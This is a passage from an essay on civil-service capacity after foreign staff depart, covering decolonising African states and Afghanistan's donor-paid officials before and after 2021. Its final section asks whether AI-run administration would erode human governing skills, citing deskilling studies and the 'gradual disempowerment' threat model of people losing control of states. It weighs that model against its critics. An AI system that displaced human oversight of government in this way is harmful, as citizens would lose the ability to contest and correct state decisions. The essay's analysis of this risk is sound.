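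Some of the skilled workers the Congo lost were African. In the town of Luluabourg, the Baluba had done nearly all the clerical and skilled work. Attacks by the rival Lulua drove them out, and the whole province's economy suffered. A better-trained Congolese civil service would have been just as exposed to this kind of violence.

The blame cannot be divided neatly between the mutiny and the missing administrators, because the mutiny caused much of the Belgians' flight, and Belgium's delay in training African officers helped cause the mutiny. If Belgium had trained Congolese doctors and technicians, the Belgians' flight would have done much less damage. More technicians would have been less likely to prevent the struggle between Kasa-Vubu and Lumumba. The Katangese authorities killed Lumumba in January 1961 with Belgians present.

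### Guinea's break with France

In September 1958, Guinea voted against joining a new French-led community, and it became independent four days later. France withdrew its officials, teachers and army doctors. By the usual estimate, about 3,000 French people left, and some of them removed or destroyed files, telephones and medical supplies. Guinea lost its foreign staff almost as suddenly as the Congo did, but they left on orders from Paris rather than in a panic.

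Guinea's government survived the sudden loss of administrators. Sékou Touré's party had branches across the country, and Guinean ministers had held some responsibility since 1957. The country had no army mutiny or secession, and Ghana and the Soviet bloc quickly offered help. Guinea's experience suggests that such a loss can badly damage services without breaking up a state.

The economy later did poorly under Touré, but the French departure is only one possible reason. His government took control of trade, left the French currency zone and persecuted opponents, many of them educated people who then fled abroad. France also tried to undermine the new currency with forged notes. By the time Touré died in 1984, these events had probably weakened the civil service more than the loss of files in 1958.

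### Tanganyika's gradual replacement

Tanganyika, which became part of Tanzania in 1964, had one of the best-regarded staffing plans in Africa, according to Baser. The government drew it up with help from the Ford Foundation, an American charity. The plan aimed for near self-sufficiency in skills by 1980 and matched scholarships to the jobs the economy would need. Recipients had to work for the government one year for each year of advanced schooling. The government filled vacancies locally and gave Africans priority, but it could hire a foreigner if no suitable citizen was available.

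Mutahaba's *The Effect of Changes in the Tanzanian Public Service System upon Administrative Productivity* reproduces official counts of who held senior and middle-grade posts at the end of each year.

| Year | Citizens | Others | Citizens' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1,170 | 3,282 | 26% |
| 1962 | 1,821 | 2,902 | 39% |
| 1964 | 3,083 | 2,306 | 57% |
| 1968 | 6,208 | 1,619 | 79% |
| 1972 | 11,988 | 745 | 94% |

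Much of this increase came from new posts. If all 3,282 non-citizens had stayed until 1972, citizens would still have held 79 percent of the jobs. The government could therefore promote thousands of Tanzanians without dismissing a foreigner for each one, but it had to pay for a much larger civil service.

The damage a departure does in the first year depends on how many posts foreigners hold and how many of the foreigners leave. If f is the share of posts they hold and x is the share of them who go, then

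share of posts emptied = f·x

In the Congo, foreigners held all the doctors' posts and about 74 percent of them left, so nearly three-quarters of the posts became empty. In Tanganyika, non-citizens also held about 74 percent of posts, but their number fell by only 12 percent in the first year. This emptied about 9 percent of posts, and newly appointed citizens more than filled the gap. Tanganyika's proportion of trained nationals was still low, and it fared better mostly because its foreigners left slowly.

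Tanganyika had a mutiny too, in January 1964, when soldiers demanded better pay and the removal of their British officers. There were smaller mutinies in Kenya and Uganda. British troops ended the Tanganyika mutiny within a week at the government's request. The number of non-citizens in higher posts fell by only 11 percent that year. Europeans suffered far less violence than in the Congo, and nobody disputed that President Julius Nyerere was entitled to ask for help. A mutiny over African promotion therefore did not have to destroy the civil administration.

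### Longer preparation in Ghana and Nigeria

Ghana and Nigeria had more time to replace European officials. Both had university colleges from 1948 and elected ministers for several years before independence. Ghanaians held most of Ghana's senior posts by 1957. Nigeria's northern region had far fewer graduates than the south, and its leaders often preferred to hire Europeans on contract because southern Nigerians might have stayed permanently and eventually controlled the region's civil service.

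Neither country's administration broke down as the Congo's did. But soldiers overthrew both governments in 1966, and Nigeria fought a civil war from 1967 to 1970. Long preparation seems to have helped keep offices running through political crises, but it did not prevent those crises. Northern fears of southern officials played some part in Nigeria's conflict, so Africanization could worsen a dispute over which Africans would get the jobs.

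### Botswana keeps its expatriates

Botswana's first president, Seretse Khama, refused to replace expatriates with unqualified nationals merely to localize faster. Nyerere had said he was willing to sacrifice some standards for speed. Foreigners stayed in many senior and technical posts in Botswana through the 1970s, while the government sent citizens for training. Botswana later had one of the fastest-growing economies in the world and a civil service with a good reputation.

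Botswana is the most encouraging case for keeping foreign officials, but it had other advantages. Prospectors found diamonds there in 1967, a year after independence, and the revenue later paid for schools, training and good salaries. Its population was small, and until 1977 it had no army that could mutiny. Diamonds alone do not explain Botswana's success, since minerals helped to divide the Congo. Competent officials, including expatriates, probably helped the country negotiate with mining companies and spend the money sensibly, but it is hard to say how much of its success was due to them.

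Khama's government also chose to keep these officials and could dismiss them. The Congolese delegates in Brussels had wanted a similar arrangement, but the Belgians left the Congo before it could begin.

### Africanization and later performance

Many people blamed Africanization when East African civil services became less efficient. In 1968, only 20 percent of Tanzania's administrative officers had a university education, although the government preferred graduates for these jobs. Mutahaba accepts that inefficiency had increased but argues that most of the work required practice more than a degree. He places more blame on badly allocated staff and cuts to senior officials' real incomes. For example, after the government ended car loans, officials used government cars for private business. These explanations are plausible, but Mutahaba has no measure of performance to test them with.

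He also thinks officials hired relatives who could not find work. European officials in Tanganyika had no such obligations, just as foreign accountants in Solomon Islands had no *wontok* to refuse. Localization could therefore have reduced efficiency even if the new officials were as skilled as the old ones.

Mukandala describes later decisions that would have strained any civil service. Tanzania had nine state enterprises in 1966 and around 420 in 1980, and civil servants were supposed to supervise them. The government abolished local authorities in 1972 and moved experienced officials from the capital to the regions. The civil service then grew by 28 percent in 1973 and 29 percent in 1974. The ruling party made major farming policies with little technical advice, and drought, oil prices and a war with Uganda added to the strain.

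The best quantitative work is on who got the jobs. Simson (2016), in *Patronage or Meritocracy?*, used census samples covering about a tenth of the population of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. She estimated how education, age, sex and birthplace affected a working person's chance of having a public job, and added ethnicity for Kenya and Uganda. Education had a large effect, while ethnicity had only a small one after she controlled for the other factors. Governments had paid for students' higher education in return for two to five years of service, and in surveys from the 1960s to the 1980s, 65 to 90 percent of working graduates in Kenya and Tanzania had public jobs. If governments were hiring nearly every graduate, politicians had little choice about whom to hire.

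Simson's findings weaken the claim that patronage filled East Africa's ministries with unqualified people, but they provide little evidence about the first Africans to replace Europeans. Her samples include people aged 25 to 55 in 2002 or 2009, so the oldest Kenyans among them were about nine at independence. She also points out that patronage could still have influenced promotions, which her data do not cover.

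Her figures on education help test the complaint that African officials were poorly trained. In Tanzania, at most 8 percent of public employees had finished secondary school in 1962, compared with 58 percent in 2006. In Kenya the share rose from at most 15 percent in 1972 to 79 percent in 2009. If poor schooling had been the main problem, performance should have improved steadily as better-educated people joined. Instead, pay and standards fell for much of this period while governments took on more staff. That fits Mutahaba's emphasis on pay. However, none of these studies compares ministries that Africanized quickly with similar ones that did so slowly, which would be the best test of whether speed had a lasting effect.

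### Who gets promoted

An expatriate who stays in a senior post keeps the service running but prevents a national from taking the job. According to Baser, Elliot Berg complained of foreign experts who blocked their counterparts' careers by staying too long. The problem is worse when the most capable nationals give up and leave, because the government then has another reason to keep the foreigner. In an extreme case, Belgium reserved every officer's post in the Congo's army for Europeans, presumably to preserve discipline. The soldiers' resentment of this caused discipline to collapse within a week of independence.

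Replacing everyone at once can block promotion too. Suppose a government fills 100 senior posts in two years with people aged 35, who will retire at 55. Hardly any of these posts will open up for the next 18 years, however well qualified the next generation is. If it fills five posts a year instead, vacancies will open up steadily, but some foreigners will stay for almost 20 years.

Tanzania postponed this problem by creating more posts, but this alone did not help people rise from the lower grades. Mutahaba cites an earlier study that found few officials had moved between the main classes of the civil service since 1964, and he blames a lack of in-service training. Kenya's army had less room to expand, and the first Africans to replace its British officers were still leading it in the 1980s.

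## Afghanistan's donor-paid civil service, before and after August 2021

Afghans already ran Afghanistan's ministries when foreign forces and most aid left in 2021, whereas most African governments still had Europeans in their senior posts at independence. But donors were paying many of the most skilled people in the Afghan ministries, often at several times the normal government rate.

In January 2002, soon after the first Taliban government fell, aid agencies found that Afghanistan's ministries had few qualified staff and little equipment. The old government had paid its employees irregularly or not at all, and many senior staff had gone abroad or taken other work. The new government could not afford to hire such people back, so donors began paying them.

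*Actions Needed to Mitigate Inconsistencies in and Lack of Safeguards* (2010), a report by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), describes two kinds of donor payment. Donors added top-ups to government employees' ordinary salaries, and they paid full salaries to Afghan "technical advisers" who worked in ministries. Officially, advisers guided and trained civil servants, but many did government jobs themselves. Both groups became known as the "second civil service" because of their high pay and senior positions.

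Ordinary civil servants depended on foreign money too. By March 2010, a trust fund had provided more than $1.3 billion for the salaries of 250,000 of them. That money went through the government's budget, whereas donors usually set the pay of the second civil service themselves and often chose its members.

| Who was paid, July 2010 | Monthly pay |
|---|---|
| Ordinary civil servants | $100–650 |
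| Senior or specialized civil servants on a higher government scale | $400–1,500 |
| Advisers whom UNDP hired | $438–2,518 |
| Advisers whom the government hired with UNDP money | $832–6,500 |
| Media staff whom the US embassy supported | $350–5,000 |
| Managers in a government programme with World Bank funding | $800–7,572 |

Some employees in the president's office had a government salary of $200 a month and received top-ups of $1,500 to $4,300 from USAID, up to about 20 times their base pay. Top-ups also varied widely between similar jobs, with one government spokesman receiving $4,600 and another $1,800. A senior official kept his $5,000 top-up when he moved to a ministry outside the programme, so USAID was paying for the person rather than the post.

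UNDP tried to narrow the gap by letting the government hire advisers itself, but the table shows that the maximum pay under this arrangement was almost $4,000 a month higher. Government control over hiring does not lower pay if a donor still covers the cost. The money also did not always go to people with scarce skills. About 30 percent of those receiving American salary support were gardeners, cooks, cleaners, drivers, guards and dormitory staff.

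### Who was on the payroll

Eight years after donors began these payments, the finance ministry asked them for the names, positions and pay of everyone they supported. In February 2010 it estimated that 17 donors were spending $45 million a year on 6,647 people, or an average of about $560 a month each.

The true numbers were higher than those reported, because UNDP had left out almost 1,000 people, about two-thirds of those it was paying, and other donors had reported their advisers but not their salary top-ups. In 2008, USAID had taken almost a year to list its own recipients, and in the process found that it was topping up the salaries of ministers and presidential advisers, which its rules prohibited.

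Even counting the missing people, the second civil service was only a few percent the size of the first. Its influence came from the jobs its members held. UNDP was paying 70 of the 105 people in the finance ministry's budget department. At the anti-corruption office, USAID-funded advisers were a tenth of the staff but headed departments. A World Bank official told SIGAR that people on donor salaries were running the government and that regular civil servants had little say. A British aid official thought the finance ministry's good results owed much to donor-funded staff, and warned that the ministry would be severely weakened if donors stopped paying them.

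Two small withdrawals of USAID funding gave some support to that warning. In December 2009 USAID stopped paying more than 490 people at the education ministry. The contractor that ran the programme had understood that the ministry would add them to its *tashkil*, the official list of government posts. But the civil service commission refused because the list was already long, the job descriptions did not justify new posts, and the salaries were too high. All of them lost their jobs, and the contractor expected the ministry to lose most of the skills it had gained. At the anti-corruption office, six of the ten advisers serving as acting department heads left soon after USAID said it would stop paying.

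Because donors were paying for the posts, the government also had little incentive to decide which ones mattered and cut the rest. An assessment of one office found that only 30 of 70 donor-funded posts were necessary.

SIGAR made ten recommendations in 2010, and the American embassy accepted them all. They included a standard pay scale, a single office to handle requests, and a way to detect people drawing several salaries. SIGAR's *Salary Support* (2017) reports that almost seven years later, the State Department had not fully carried out eight and USAID had not fully carried out five. Both agencies had adopted standard pay scales, but the State Department had sent money through the Afghan payroll system without checking whether the system could account for it.

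By then the two agencies had spent at least $27.8 million on salary support since 2010, or roughly $4 million a year. American agencies had been paying more than $1 million a month in early 2010, so direct American payments had probably fallen substantially. These figures exclude the trust funds, through which the United States also helped pay Afghan salaries.

### Attempts to merge the two pay systems

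Donors paid different rates for the same work, and nearly all of them paid more than the government. The differences among donors were easier to fix. At a conference in Kabul in July 2010, donors and the government agreed to seek a common pay scale within six months. This eventually led to the national technical assistance scale, which a presidential decree applied to all donors. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Civilian Wage Bill Management Five-Year Policy*, the scale's eight bands matched the eight grades of the civil service but paid much more. Many advisers had still not moved to the new scale when the ministry wrote this policy.

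The most ambitious attempt to bring skilled people into the regular civil service was Capacity Building for Results. The World Bank sought $350 million for it in its *Emergency Project Paper on a Proposed ARTF Grant* (2011). The programme recruited people on merit for senior civil-service posts and paid them on the national technical assistance scale for a few years. Because these were regular government posts, the recruits avoided the problem that had cost the education ministry's staff their jobs. Devex's *Capacity Building for Results Program* lists the removal of "parallel delivery structures" among the programme's aims.

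According to Afghanistan's Ministry of Finance, the government agreed with the World Bank to move the priority posts fully onto the government's budget over three years. Directors and directors-general held nearly half of the posts that still depended on project money, so ending that money suddenly could have disrupted the government's work. The World Bank rated the programme's outcome moderately unsatisfactory. It concluded that projects in fragile states should expect difficulty getting political approval, and that leadership is important in starting reform.

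It is also hard to set salaries when a ministry takes over donor-paid staff. Suppose a ministry pays 950 people $200 a month and donors pay another 50 people $2,000. The ministry's wage bill is $190,000. If it takes over the 50 salaries unchanged, the bill rises by more than half, to $290,000. If it cuts them to $200, most of the 50 will probably leave, and if it raises everyone to $2,000, the bill reaches $2 million. Paying the 50 people $800 would add only $40,000, but some would still leave, and their colleagues might question earning a quarter as much. The president's office chose a similar compromise when USAID's payments ended. It planned to pay about half of the old top-ups from the government's budget, but its senior officials still worried that people would leave.

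The finance ministry's wage policy proposed small professional "cadres" in fields such as customs, procurement and public finance. Members would have to prove their qualifications and would receive an allowance on top of basic pay. Once a cadre existed, the government body it served would have three years to phase out donor-style advisers in that profession. Meanwhile, the ministry would freeze advisers' pay so that inflation reduced its value.

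Freezing advisers' pay could save money, but it could not by itself narrow the gap between their pay and civil servants' pay, because the policy also froze the basic civil-service scale. Only the new allowances could narrow it. Concentrating them on a small group made sense because the typical civil servant already earned more than the typical private employee, while the government paid too little to compete for technical specialists.

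To run such a scheme, the ministry needed to know who worked for the government and what they could do. It could not reliably verify the identity of everyone on the payroll, and the education ministry's payroll did not match the official list of its posts. The policy also acknowledged that in fragile states people may hold jobs as part of a political settlement, so making them compete for those jobs on merit can cause unrest. The republic fell before the policy's five-year term was over, so it is impossible to know how well the cadres would have worked.

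### The finance ministry's rise and decline

The finance ministry's record was among the best arguments for paying skilled Afghans well. Alokozai and Payenda (2023), in *Analysing Taliban's Budget Expenditures and Revenues*, report that government revenue rose from $132 million in 2002–03 to more than $2 billion in 2020–21. Both had been senior officials at the ministry, Khalid Payenda as minister, but outside assessments were also fairly positive. Wescott, in *Evaluating World Bank Support*, found that by 2011 Afghanistan had a relatively strong framework for managing public money but weak capacity to process procurement. USIP's *Revitalizing Afghanistan's Ministry of Finance* (March 2021) calls the ministry one of the country's more capable and says revenue peaked at 14 percent of GDP, about twice the 2008 share.

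USIP credits competent Afghan leaders, some freedom from political interference, and the use of technical support to build Afghan skills. Donors paid so many of the people involved that it is hard to say how much of the ministry's capacity belonged to the state. Blum and Rogger found that civil servants largely ran the treasury by 2015, while the budget department still relied on donor-paid nationals, which suggests that the state's share varied even within one ministry.

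Much of the later damage came from Afghan politics. President Ashraf Ghani, who had been a reforming finance minister, replaced the minister in July 2018. Three of the four deputy ministers soon changed too, and over the next year and a half three people served as deputy minister for revenue and customs. The heads of the treasury, budget, customs and revenue departments also changed. In February 2020 a presidential decree ordered the ministry's main departments to become separate units under the president's office. Ghani's government abandoned the plan within two months, but uncertainty about it had already hurt morale. Late that year, the president's office ordered the ministry to dismiss 138 of its officials, but the ministry seems to have carried out only part of the order.

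Revenue grew strongly from 2015 to 2018. In 2019 it rose by only 0.3 percent, excluding central bank transfers, and tax receipts fell by 4 percent. Revenue fell by 14 percent in 2020, although the pandemic makes that year a poor test of management. USIP saw signs of recovery under a new minister in early 2021. The ministry's staff and systems had survived two bad years, but frequent changes at the top had made them less useful. De Weijer had seen a similar decline at the rural development ministry after a gifted minister left.

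### When the money stopped

Before August 2021, donors financed about 75 percent of Afghan public spending. This figure appears to include a lot of money that never entered the government's accounts. Within the government's budget, grants made up 226 billion of 396 billion afghanis in 2020, or 57 percent. By either measure, very few governments have lost so much of their funding so suddenly.

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021. Many senior officials and specialists fled, and aid to the government stopped. Yet *Taxing the Afghan Nation* (Clark 2022) reports that the system that calculates customs duties was operating again 15 days later. Alokozai and Payenda write that technical staff at the finance ministry had to persuade the new rulers that public finance had changed since the 1990s and now required sophisticated systems. The Taliban kept the systems for revenue, customs, budgeting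 and spending, along with the technical staff who maintained them.

Venner (2023), in *The legacy of technical assistance in Afghanistan*, followed the finance ministry's website and social media. The ministry's posts showed that it was still using SIGTAS for taxes, ASYCUDA for customs and AFMIS for treasury records of government spending, all of which had come from foreign technical assistance. Officials also began preparing the 2023–24 budget with a two-day seminar for government departments, as their predecessors had done. Many of the men foreign advisers had trained were still in their jobs.

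Venner is careful about her evidence, although she was one of those advisers from 2003 to 2007 and might be expected to look for lasting results. A promotional video for a tax system does not show how well people use it, and members of the public replied to the ministry's posts with complaints about access to the systems, unfair recruitment and late salaries and pensions. Clark and Alokozai and Payenda support her main point with other evidence, including interviews with taxpayers and a former minister's knowledge of the systems.

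None of the trained women Venner had in mind kept their jobs. The Taliban have kept many women out of public-sector work and banned girls and women from secondary and higher education. The trained women lost their jobs because of a political decision, and would have lost them even if donors had trained them perfectly. The education ban also halves the number of people the government can recruit as future accountants.

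The survival of the finance systems is only indirect evidence about the second civil service, because the technical staff who stayed may have been regular civil servants, former advisers or both. A count of the donor-paid staff who accepted government wages is hard to find. Without one, nobody can tell whether the advisers had passed on their skills or stayed because other employers had disappeared.

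### Almost as much revenue from a much poorer country

In May 2022 the Taliban government forecast revenue of 187 billion afghanis for the year. The republic had raised 170 billion in 2020 and just over 200 billion in 2019, although one-off transfers had inflated the 2019 total. Clark notes that Afghan forecasts tend to be optimistic, and the World Bank expected only 150 billion. Later in the year the government raised its target to about $2.2 billion, or almost 200 billion afghanis. None of the 2022 figures is a final count, but even the World Bank's estimate was only 12 percent below the 2020 total, although the economy had shrunk by more than a fifth.

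Revenue held up mainly because of customs. Receipts from other taxes roughly halved as businesses closed and people lost their salaries, while duties on imports such as fuel, wheat and medicine stayed fairly steady. The afghani's fall raised the value of these duties in local currency. More importantly, more of what traders paid now reached the treasury. One study of a major border crossing under the republic had estimated that only a quarter did. Officials had to pay a share to the powerful patrons to whom they owed their posts, and the Taliban insurgents collected money too. In a World Bank survey in late 2021, only two of 48 firms that had cleared goods through customs since the takeover reported making an unofficial payment.

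This makes it harder to judge state capacity by performance after outsiders leave. The republic's customs service already had the software and many of the trained staff, but its officials and their patrons profited from ignoring the rules. When new rulers enforced those rules, results improved even though the foreign advisers had gone. Part of the apparent shortage of skill was therefore a lack of political will, as in Malawi, where officials bypassed controls.

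The Taliban also had experience from their years as insurgents, when they taxed farmers, traders and aid projects, and the head of their financial commission became finance minister. Some of Clark's interviewees described tax collectors as menacing, and a few reported flat charges on every household that had no basis in the finance ministry's rules. High revenue is partly evidence of coercion, which Hanson and Sigman list as a separate kind of state capacity.

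The Taliban government was also attempting less than the republic had. Its planned budget for 2022–23 was about $2.6 billion, compared with spending of more than $5 billion in 2020–21. Development spending had reached around $2 billion in 2020, all of it from donors. The new budget planned about $300 million for development but had no money to pay for it. Security ministries received half of the budget, and the education ministry received about a fifth, entirely for teachers' salaries. Health received about 2 percent, while aid agencies and contracted NGOs kept many clinics open. As of early 2023, pensioners had received nothing since the takeover.

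Some reforms did not survive. The Taliban abolished parliament, so no legislature approves the budget, and they now publish only a few headline totals. They also reduced the civil service commission and merged it into another office. A ruler who needs revenue has good reason to keep a customs system, but much less reason to publish a budget or keep an independent commission that could limit his choice of officials.

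### What collapsed in 2021

SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) concludes that American nation-building in Afghanistan ended in "complete U.S. failure". SIGAR judges the effort against the goal of a stable, democratic and accountable government, and by that standard the verdict is hard to dispute. The agency also blames the reconstruction for keeping the Afghan government dependent and feeding corruption. The report does not assess how well the Taliban's ministries work now, so its verdict is compatible with Venner's observation that tax clerks were still using the same software.

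SIGAR attributes the government's fall mostly to political causes. Ghani's government did not believe the United States would leave, and American negotiators excluded it from their talks with the Taliban. Ghani relied on a small circle of loyalists, and the republic had long struggled with corruption and a lack of legitimacy. A better-trained budget department could have done little about most of these problems.

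The army and police are stronger evidence of the harm from dependence. The United States spent about $90 billion on them and modelled them on its own forces, so they needed skills and support that Afghanistan could not supply alone. When that support was withdrawn, morale collapsed. The finance ministry lost its foreign support in the same month and kept working, but the comparison is not entirely fair to the army, because the ministry's clerks could work for the Taliban and the soldiers had to fight them.

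Administrative failure contributed to the military collapse. On 14 August 2021, the day before Kabul fell, the police payroll listed 112,924 people and recorded 93.5 percent of them as present, although the Taliban already held most of the country. Payenda later estimated that the security forces had 40,000 to 50,000 real members, not the 300,000 that American officials cited.

### The administration since then

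In *Where Is the Taliban Regime Three Years In?*, Byrd (2024) thinks the Taliban inherited a functioning government with many educated mid-level staff, and restored its computer systems after short interruptions. In the revenue-raising ministries, officials from the republic still helped with daily management but could not make decisions. The Taliban had placed their own senior members at the top of nearly every ministry and often moved them between posts. Byrd suspects the emir rotated them to keep rivals from building power bases. The republic's finance ministry had suffered from similar turnover, though the Taliban have remained more united than Ghani's government was.

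Byrd also warns that the administration could slowly decline. Skilled people may keep emigrating, computer systems may deteriorate, and the Taliban may fill lower posts with unqualified former fighters. In the illustrative model of lost practice, the remaining officials would keep their routine skills because they use them every day, but each departure would lower the government's capacity unless it trained a successor.

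Detailed public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is scarce, so it is unclear how far this decline has gone. The Taliban publish little about spending, and SIGAR, whose quarterly reports were a major source on Afghan institutions, was due to close on 31 January 2026. Revenue totals alone would not show the decline reliably, because customs receipts can stay high for years while the offices that plan budgets or maintain software lose their best people.

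## Would an AI system that runs administration erode human capacity to govern?

Afghanistan's tax clerks were able to keep working after August 2021 partly because they had used their computer systems every day. An AI system might do that daily work itself and leave officials to read its reports. If the supplier later raised its price, or the system began making serious mistakes, the government might want people to do the work again, but their ability to do it would depend on what they still knew.

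### What governments had handed over by late 2026

Governments still use AI mostly to help with paperwork. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025 and found that 68 percent had used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). More than 70 percent of these users wrote emails with it, while few used it to deal directly with the public. The respondents came from an online panel, so they probably use AI more than their colleagues do.

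Much of this use is unofficial. In the EU countries, 65 percent of respondents used generative AI, but only 19 percent said their organization had adopted AI. A ministry whose staff use AI unofficially can't easily know which tasks they have stopped doing themselves.

AI seems to have changed routine administration less than policy work. In Britain's two big tax and benefits departments, 22 percent of staff said AI saved them an hour or more a week, compared with at least half at the Treasury, according to Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025*.

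Some governments plan to go much further. The United Arab Emirates wants AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to transform half of its government sectors, services and processes within two years. Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that the country had signed up its first 17 partners by late November 2026. The Netherlands plans to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15 percent of the total, and save €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). These are targets, and documented cases of a government giving an AI system a whole function, such as payroll, are hard to find. Evidence on returning such work to people therefore has to come from other kinds of automation and other jobs.

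### Fewer junior posts

Aid agencies can weaken a ministry by hiring away its accountants at higher pay. An AI system doesn't take the ministry's staff, but the ministry may stop hiring beginners because the system does their work.

Suppose a payroll office has ten senior officials and five juniors, and one senior retires each year. If the office stops recruiting, it can promote a junior after each of the first five retirements, so it will still have ten senior officials after five years, but it will have no staff after fifteen. The managers who made the decision may have left long before anyone notices a shortage.

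Students at the London School of Economics argue in *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities* that the tasks AI automates most easily are often the ones in which professionals develop judgement. This is plausible for payroll, where a clerk who has checked a thousand ordinary claims is more likely to notice a strange one. But some junior work teaches very little. If the office still hired beginners, they could spend the time they once spent retyping forms on harder cases.

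### Learning with AI and losing skills to it

The best experiment on learning comes from programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

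Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
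| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, the table is some evidence that people can learn while using AI if they keep trying to understand the work. The experiment took about an hour and tested a new skill, so it is more relevant to a new clerk than to an experienced one.

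The best-known evidence about experienced people comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when working without the software. The rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software to 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months afterwards. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the patients or the season might account for some of the fall.

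A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used similar software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before and 27.2 percent after. The odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95 percent interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjusting for differences between patients. The Polish estimate, which adjusts for other factors, was 0.69. The Norwegian doctors probably did not lose as much skill as the Polish result suggests, though they may have lost a little. They had also done no better with the software than without it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it.

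The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors did improve with the software, from 31.9 to 39.5 percent, but showed no clear gain once it was removed. Shen and Tamkin describe similar findings in office work, where people wrote better performance reviews and welcome emails with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone.

Together, these studies are stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning than that it makes experts forget. But the doctors still held the instrument and examined every patient. Officials whose AI system ran the payroll would get far less practice, so their skills could decline more.

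Interviews and surveys suggest how AI might affect people's capacity to do office work. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared they could not do parts of their job without AI, although another used ChatGPT to learn on the job. Programmers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they discussed problems with colleagues less often, but solved hard problems independently about as often as without it.

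Research on civil servants' use of AI has mostly focused on time savings. *Generative AI rollout in government*, by Sturdy and Dobson, reports that a British trial with 20,000 civil servants put the potential saving at nearly two working weeks per person each year. It is hard to find a study in which officials lose access to the AI after a year and are tested on what they can do without it.

### Who answers for a decision

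Automation can also make it harder to challenge the government. Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, known as Robodebt, treated its calculations as correct unless recipients proved them wrong. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that the system kept the cabinet from seeing the harm, and that an office run by people would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. That may be true, but the public inquiry also blamed ministers and senior officials. Robodebt used a crude averaging rule, not modern AI, and the government stopped relying on that rule in 2019. Automated decisions can be reversed, at least where officials still know how to assess a case.

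If a commercial AI system is involved in a wrong decision, the minister could blame the supplier, and the supplier could say it followed the ministry's instructions. If nobody in the ministry can work out who is right, voters can't either. Governments are already worried about depending on foreign suppliers. The Dutch government says it will favour domestic and European ones, and the United Arab Emirates wants to run at least 90 percent of its AI agents on secure government infrastructure. These policies would protect a ministry from a supplier that cuts off access, but they would not improve its staff's ability to check decisions.

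A low price could make an AI administrator permanent. Cambodia's government took clinics back from NGOs partly because the NGOs were expensive, and donors to any foreign mission eventually want to stop paying. If an AI system costs a tenth as much as the clerks it replaced, a finance minister would have little financial reason to ask for an exit plan.

The amount of work may also grow. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and colleagues documented 84 cases in 11 countries of what they call "agentic flooding", a surge of complaints, court claims and other requests that people produce with AI. Suppose ten officials once handled 1,000 complaints a month, and an AI system now handles 5,000. To take the work back, the ministry would need fifty equally productive officials, even if the original ten had kept all their skills.

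### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the broadest argument that people could lose control of government if AI ran its administration. It points out that citizens influence a state by voting, and also because the state needs their taxes, their work in its offices and their service in its army. Officials and soldiers can also refuse an order. If AI did most of this work, a state would have less reason to care what people wanted.

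Human capacity to govern could erode without anyone planning it. Each ministry adopts AI because it is faster and cheaper, rulers like administrators who don't build up power of their own, and countries fear falling behind their rivals. Employers and workers may also stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it, even if it can't yet. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become permanent, and say nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

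They compare a state that taxes AI companies' profits instead of wages to one that lives on oil money, because both would have less need to bargain with their citizens. Critics of aid make the same argument about governments that rely on aid instead of taxes. This seems more likely to happen in a country that is home to large AI companies than in a fragile state, which would be paying a foreign supplier and would still have to raise the money at home.

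*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the argument to skill. It argues that institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and delegate more to AI, people then lose their skills, and eventually nobody can contest the AI's decisions. Each step is plausible, but the studies of doctors and programmers address only the loss of skill, and their results are mixed.

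Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People organize, governments change course, and societies rarely move towards disaster without resisting. There are already some signs of this. France is giving all public sector workers an AI assistant but says it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants. The economist Marieke Blom notes that the Dutch government hired more people again after earlier job cuts.

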